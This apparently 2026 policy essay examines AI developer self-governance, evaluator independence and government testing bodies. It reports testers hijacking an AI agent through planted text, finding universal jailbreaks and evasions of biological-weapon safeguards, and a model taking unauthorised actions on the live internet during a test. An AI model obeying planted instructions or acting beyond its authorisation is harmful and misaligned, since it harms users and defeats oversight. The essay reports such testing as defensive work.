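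In the February version of its policy, Anthropic promises a delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. By September, an outside critic was describing Anthropic as the leader, and the company's chief executive was warning of catastrophic damage within a year. But only Anthropic's leadership could decide whether the conditions for a delay had been met.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier development, with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.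 A developer can ask for common limits and still want the final say on releases within them, but Amodei evidently does not think Anthropic's own framework is enough, since he wants the law to set the company's pace.

### "Not a safe AI company"

By then, many people no longer accepted Anthropic's assurances. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Meanwhile, Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

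The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for AI safety. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The statement's wording helped to hold its supporters together. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a complaint that people who want fewer rules can share. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's own announcement accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which is a complaint from people who want stronger rules. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow a safety bill, SB 1047, and in 2025 it endorsed another, SB 53.

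The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its main pledge in February, but it announced the new policy in a public post the day it took effect. The charge that the company is racing to build the technology it warns about is harder to answer. According to Constantin, the center says Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

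In his November essay, Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, because recruits and customers reward it and rivals then copy it. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Withholding Mythos Preview is a good example. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing he said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, but does not present the remark as a reply to the statement.

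The dispute is mostly about trust. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It offers no evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than other companies'. Because people chose whether to sign, the thousand signatures do not measure how common this distrust is. The sale of shares gives the critics another reason for concern, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to a costly delay. In September Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

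### Whether a regulator would have done better

Anthropic withdrew a safety promise in February without needing anyone's permission, which is enough to show that a developer can do so. But even a long list of such cases would not show how often developers judge badly, because the known incidents are mostly ones that companies searched for and chose to report. A company that holds back from training a model may also never mention it. The true record could therefore be better or worse than the public one.

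These cases also don't establish that a regulator would have chosen more wisely. A public body with no shares to sell might have kept the promise to pause, and it would have had no investors among the first users of Mythos. But one of the summer's incidents happened in a British government laboratory, and US officials disrupted existing users of Mythos 5 when they restricted it. A fair comparison would require developers and regulators to judge the same model on the same evidence. A government tester with full access could record its verdict on each new model before the developer announced a decision, and publish it later. After some years, people could check both sets of verdicts against what the released models had done, though they would not learn whether the unreleased models had been safe.

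## The charge that a small, closely connected group decides

Outsiders would learn less from comparing a developer's verdicts with a public tester's if the people making them were former colleagues who thought alike. Critics of the AI safety field believe this is already the case. They often combine three complaints: a few unelected people hold the power, those people share an outlook, and the rules they ask for would protect their companies from competition. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a close group of friends might write a rule that cost all of them money.

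### Too few people

The day after Amodei published his September essay on slowing down, the investor Gavin Baker wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Baker thought Amodei was sincere but also thought the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

Nobody disputes that the leaders of a handful of companies make most release decisions, but people disagree about the remedy. Backers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, fear that new rules would give the frontier companies even more power. Olson names Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the business leaders who have embraced such models, which are generally cheaper and can be adapted with a company's own data. These leaders have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs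 the models. Giving a public agency the final decision would also put a few people in charge, though voters could eventually replace the politicians who appointed them.

### A shared outlook

Critics usually call the group's shared outlook effective altruism, after a movement that Oxford philosophers started in 2009 to work out how to do the most good with time and money, using evidence and reason. Some members concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both, and many of them went to work at leading AI companies or funded safety research.

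The connections are real. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with roots in the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. David Sacks describes the organisations around the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

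In September 2026 a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the memo accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". It used "The Anthropic knot" to describe the ties between Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, who once led an AI safety philanthropy. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and the welfare of shrimp, without tying any of them directly to Amodei. It would have been more persuasive if it had named a safety decision that the marriage changed.

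Critics on the left object to the same outlook for a different reason. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harm their products already do, while they grow very rich. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for seven philosophies, including effective altruism, that they trace to common traditions (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI regulation with drone regulation. Regulators hired aviation engineers to study drones that might hit passenger jets, and Greenwood imagines a country that had instead paid new graduates and drone bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs.

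Sacks thinks the outlook leads to too much regulation, and Lennard thinks it directs attention to the wrong harms. Both could be partly right if evaluators gave too much weight to rare catastrophes and too little to common harms. The subjects evaluators study are some evidence of whether they do. METR's stated mission centres on catastrophic mistakes and loss of control, but another evaluator, Transluce, has studied how models behave on mental health topics.

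Fear of catastrophe is also no longer limited to one movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But effective altruists are not typical of the public. In a 2024 survey, they were 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32. They may share the public's worry but disagree with most people about how much medical progress to give up for safety.

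### Rules that protect the companies they bind

The complaint about market position is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule serves the companies it is meant to restrain. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or hampering substitutes for their products.

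Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million consumers $2 each. The gains and losses both total $500 million, but each company has reason to hire lobbyists and hardly any consumer has reason to read the bill, so politicians hear mostly from the companies. Stigler tested his theory on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, and found looser limits where farmers had more trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. This kind of influence doesn't require bribes, and can operate even when the people involved are as sincere as Baker believes Amodei is.

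According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. The effect would depend on the rule. If a law let every company advance by at most five points a year on some scale of capability, a company 20 points ahead of its rival would stay 20 points ahead. If the law instead set a ceiling that no company could pass until better safeguards existed, the rival would catch up. Amodei's November proposal refers to speed limits, so Sacks and Gurley have reason to ask for the details.

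Compliance costs can protect incumbents too. If an annual audit costs $5 million whatever the developer's size, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million would cap the cost at 1% of revenue. California's SB 53 places its main publishing duties on developers above that line, which is evidence against the charge, since a law meant to keep out newcomers would hardly exempt them. A duty to be able to recall any model would be evidence for the charge. Developers that publish their weights could not comply, whatever their size, so the duty would remove some of the cheapest competition. There might be a good safety case for such a duty, but it should not rest on the word of companies that would benefit from the rule.

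Lobbying records are mixed and provide poor evidence of an industry-wide plan. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, though they should have united behind it if strict rules mainly protected the largest developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later funded a political group that fights state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A narrower suspicion remains that Anthropic supports only rules it already meets, because the bill it endorsed, SB 53, largely required disclosures it was already making. A company that does this gives up little and may burden a less careful rival, although the rival's lack of care is also a reason to have the rule.

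Capture can also occur without a law. Under the September accord, six companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors. Stigler's worry about an industry setting the terms of its own regulation applies to that arrangement at least as much as to a statute with public limits. Sacks, who warns of capture, treated the accord as sufficient.

Developers answer that they have proposed limits on themselves. Anthropic, for example, promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. This answer is convincing when a limit binds only the company that proposes it, because it puts no competitor at a disadvantage. A limit on every company can still favour its sponsor if rivals lose more. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, raises the opposite suspicion, that voluntary inspection might keep legislators away. A critic who held both suspicions could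 treat almost anything a developer did as bad faith, so the terms of a rule are a better guide than its sponsors' motives.

### METR and its ties

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, is the best test of whether evaluators are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

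METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are what these companies sell, so the gift is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points to earlier funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic. It paid for the research centre from which METR grew and financed a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

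In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees the same pattern across the field of billionaires investing in AI companies while also funding the charities that set up evaluators. He quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether full disclosure would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. He thinks most people would say that a similar arrangement between oil companies and an environmental inspector fails this test.

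METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than a diagram of its connections. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and framing METR faulted. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have avoided both findings. Neither stopped a release, though, so they don't show how METR would behave if a verdict could cost Anthropic billions.

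Readers also cannot check all of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, even though METR's ties give people reason to hesitate.

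### Which ties a rule can deal with

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since someone who has trained such a model knows where to look for problems. But Greenwood's drone comparison suggests that the field is small partly because its funders recruited from a narrow circle. People in a small field can also avoid some ties.

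Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the standard that a forum of evaluators wrote for its members. Members state on a checklist whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, and the answer on the form was still "No". The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Requiring evaluators to disclose interests from the past four years would exclude nobody, whereas banning former employees for that long would exclude many of the most knowledgeable evaluators. An evaluator who wants a job at the company can also leave the assessment before discussing one.

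| Tie | Example | What a rule can do | What the rule leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Free tokens from developers | Ban gifts and shareholdings, and pay for tokens from a public fund | The evaluator's wish to be invited back |
| Employment | Job talks during an assessment | Require disclosure, waiting periods and withdrawal from the case | Hopes of a job that nobody has discussed yet |
| Family | An investigator's marriage to a board member | Take that person off the case | Colleagues who know the couple |
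| Belief | A shared fear of losing control of AI | Very little, except to require published evidence | Mistakes that the whole group makes |

Evaluators disagree about taking payment from developers. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges developers a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and other grants from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer, and free tokens can too, though less visibly.

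Money can also bias an evaluator against a company. Anthropic invested in the research firm Goodfire in 2025, and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that American heart associations count ties to a competitor as conflicts of interest when they write medical guidelines, and let panel members with such ties discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

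Conflict-of-interest rules can't deal with beliefs in the same way. An agency that disqualified everyone with a view on whether AI might escape human control would exclude people who consider the idea absurd as well as those who take it seriously. Beliefs matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is here. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence about risk to be public, which would let people with different beliefs check the reasoning. Redactions like those in November make that harder.

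Developers could also hire evaluators from other circles. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a consulting firm, alongside METR. Accenture is less likely to share the outlook that critics complain of, but it has a business partnership with Anthropic and sells services built on Claude. Anthropic's test of independence excludes evaluators who depend on it financially, so whether Accenture passes is a judgment about how much of that business it could afford to lose.

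### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November the argument about outlook turned to whether people should ever give up decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, called the idea of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone there thinks it is good.

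The sources are anonymous and the named critics work for Anthropic's competitors, so Amodei's public remarks are stronger evidence. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

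An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman endorsed this complaint (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will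 to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) observed that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

His distinction between governing and doing a task works for cars and cancer drugs, but some jobs involve both. An AI that decided which patients a public hospital treated first would be doing a task and also exercising public power. Engineers can measure whether it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, but not how much control people should give up in return. If employees of one company lean towards the same answer, the public has reason to want the decision made outside the company, even if the employees turn out to be right.

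### Government experts from the same pool

Moving the experts into government would not necessarily change their outlook. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and led AI safety at the US government institute that became CAISI before he joined the OpenAI foundation's board. The UK AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and helps to fund METR, which also has a contract with the European AI Office.

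Employing testers in government would do more to address concerns about power and money. A statute can give public testers a mandate that no developer or charity can give. US law also makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, those of a spouse, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. METR's evaluator had to follow only METR's own policy, whereas a federal tester in the same position would generally have had to leave the assessment.

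Stigler's theory, however, is about government. A company has more to gain from influencing an agency that can block a release than a nonprofit that can only publish a report, and an official who hopes to work for a laboratory in three years may go easy on its models long before any job negotiation begins. Elected leaders can also impose their own outlook. In September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax", and a president who thinks so might appoint testers who agree with him. To avoid a staff who all share the companies' outlook or the president's, an agency could hire people from aviation safety and bank supervision to work beside those who have trained frontier models. The newcomers would need time to learn the technology, but they would have fewer friends at the companies and less reason to want a job there.

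## What government technical bodies have been able to do

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each set up a technical body for frontier AI in 2023 or 2024. Government testers have found serious flaws that skilled developers missed, but the US body, which is closest to most of the leading companies, had a bad year in 2026.

### Powers, money and access

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called the change "pro-innovation, pro-science" in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

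According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task closer to trade negotiation than to testing. CAISSI cannot demand access to a model or stop a release, and no statute defines its duties, so each administration can change them.

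Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, because CAISI is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government created in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model either. It has reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Press comparisons of its funding with CAISSI's differ only because they use different figures for the American budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published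 by ABC News, says CAISSI gets about an eighth as much, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding, which implies just under $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISSI's staff.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which equals the cost of the three-month delay in the earlier worked example, so the power to order a withdrawal is probably the stronger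 threat.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that includes lawyers, policy officers and people who promote the use of AI in industry. The office contracts out some of its technical work, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help assessing dangerous capabilities.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access to a model | No | No | Yes |
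| Legal power to stop a release | No | No | Can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus a loan | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all |
| Main publications | Model evaluations, guidance on testing | Model evaluations, research, a report on trends | A code of practice and guidelines for developers |

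The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can set a standard, test against it and act on the result, but its enforcement powers are four months old, so there is little record to judge. The American and British testers have a longer record but depend on companies' goodwill. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that companies in the United States grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both have seen the arrangement from the government's side. A tester who depends on this kind of access has a reason to avoid annoying the company before the next release.

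### What government tests have found

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it that the company had missed. The flaws seemed harmless on their own because other defences blocked their use. The testers got past those defences by also hijacking the agent, which means planting text that the agent reads and obeys as if it came from the user. An attacker who did the same could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. In September OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day.

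UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic gave both governments' testers access to its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. In response to one evasion technique the testers found, Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of just blocking the technique.

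These cases are good evidence that government testers can help even companies with large security teams. But the companies chose which findings to describe, so the cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. The testers' work also depended on generous access. OpenAI, for example, let the British testers use versions of its models without the usual refusals and see the reasoning of the system that monitored those models.

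UK AISI also publishes its broader results. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Safeguards had still become much harder to break. Testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

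CAISSI may since have fallen behind UK AISI. Transformer notes that the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so it might well find fewer. But developers write these documents, and they may have left out CAISSI's findings because they were classified or because CAISSI asked them to.

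The most detailed government results from 2026 concern Chinese models. On July 17, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. The testers judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from six months before, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (working attacks on particular software flaws), and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. It seemed harder to hijack than other open Chinese models.

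UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) six days later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had made Kimi K3 available on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The testers asked the model to build attacks using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. They also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

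| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit test | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real one. One success in ten shows that the model can complete this attack, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

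The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks. A criminal might prefer a less capable Chinese model that agrees to help over a more capable American one that refuses, so the gap in the table is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous in practice.

Neither assessment records any change by the developer. Once Moonshot released the weights, it could no longer change the model for everyone, and UK AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Government testing can most easily lead to changes in a product when the developer cooperates and the testing happens before release. For Kimi K3, network defenders were best placed to use the results, and they had four days' warning before the weights were due to be released.

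Government testers also make mistakes, and public ownership does not make a laboratory secure. The British institute made such a mistake when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, in which an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. It also cites unnamed sources who said the department had picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring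 formalities.

In May the department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

Trump's executive order of June 2 then gave other agencies much of the work of testing models' hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to build a classified set of tests and decide which models were powerful enough to count. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

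The Wall Street Journal reported in the same June 9 article that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Keeping a working attack method secret is easy to defend, but pausing all public reports also withholds results that would not help an attacker, such as whether a model passed.

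Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a June 26 letter (Budd, 2026). He asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The pause was less complete than the headlines suggested. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both appeared in July, and CAISSI has continued to issue guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft advice on measuring how much an AI system helps someone do a dangerous task. But both July assessments were of foreign competitors' models, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Americans who wanted to know what government testers thought of the latest American models had to rely mostly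 on the developers' documents or on British testers.

Fall resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why the White House had ousted both directors, why the testing agreements had disappeared from the website, and what justified blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026). He was also concerned about what the evaluations of Chinese models now left out. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish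 the results "as appropriate", but it reportedly no longer published them. Khanna's claim that Fall was ousted conflicts with the department's account, and nobody has published evidence that would show which is correct.

Then control moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would start reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

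### Whether closeness to the White House helps

The case for the move is that CAISSI had little influence where it was, and even independent testers can't prevent much harm if nobody consults them. In June, when the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, CAISSI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. Transformer found that his office's work had little effect on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made.

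Supporters also hope for more money. Kratsios, one of the center's overseers, told a House committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". His support is useful, but Congress sets the budget, and members of both parties were already trying to raise it.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy. Critics can point to Cairncross, who helped stop the public reports in June and now oversees some of the people who wrote them. An official who reports to him and thinks a model is unsafe would need his permission to tell anyone but him.

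UK AISI is also part of the executive. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. According to Transformer, these connections help explain why the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Yet it still publishes evaluations and has tested American models whose developers were not obliged to give it access. So access to the head of government does not necessarily stop a testing body from publishing. Its freedom to publish without a political appointee's approval matters more than where it sits in government, and CAISI lost much of that freedom while it was still at Commerce.

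### Finding people who can test a model

Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that fewer than 1% go into government.

Pay is the obvious reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that AI companies often give new PhDs total pay worth twice the cap for the vast majority of government workers. The ordinary federal scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, which implies roughly $390,000 for a first job. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, probably because it includes special scales, and calls that a fraction of what industry offers even to people of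 middling talent. The institute is close to Trump and seldom agrees with the Federation, so their agreement here carries some weight.

Higher salaries would quickly use up the present budget of $10 million, which would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each and leave nothing for computers, travel or secure offices. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Both want a larger agency, but their estimates are not high compared with what the British government already spends.

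Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job. At that pace, someone who applied to CAISI on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have started in mid-July, a month after the government blocked that model's successor.

Governments partly address this by bringing in experts temporarily. Kratsios told Congress that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", and CAISI advertises places for guest researchers and joint projects with nonprofits alongside ordinary federal jobs. Temporary experts bring up-to-date knowledge, and a company researcher who would never pursue a government career might accept a two-year post. But they leave just as they have learned how the government works, and those on loan from an employer with an interest in the result bring back the conflicts of interest that public employment was supposed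 to reduce. An agency can use temporary experts safely if it has a permanent core of staff, but if it relies mainly on them, it has to keep rebuilding its expertise.

The United Kingdom shows that a government can recruit well, at least for a while. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the original taskforce, reported that when he arrived in June 2023 the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. He ran the taskforce like a start-up, recruited from the leading laboratories and universities, and measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience, which reached 50 by September and 150 by the end of October. The institute later advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for OpenAI, where Leung had worked before. It could also offer early access to unreleased models from several competing developers,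 which no company can offer.

Being in London helped recruitment, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and many researchers did not have to move. Political support helped too, and the United States weakened its own in April. Most people who have trained frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies. If a job at one of them can end a government appointment in four days, the next candidate will think harder about leaving a well-paid post, whatever salary the government offers.

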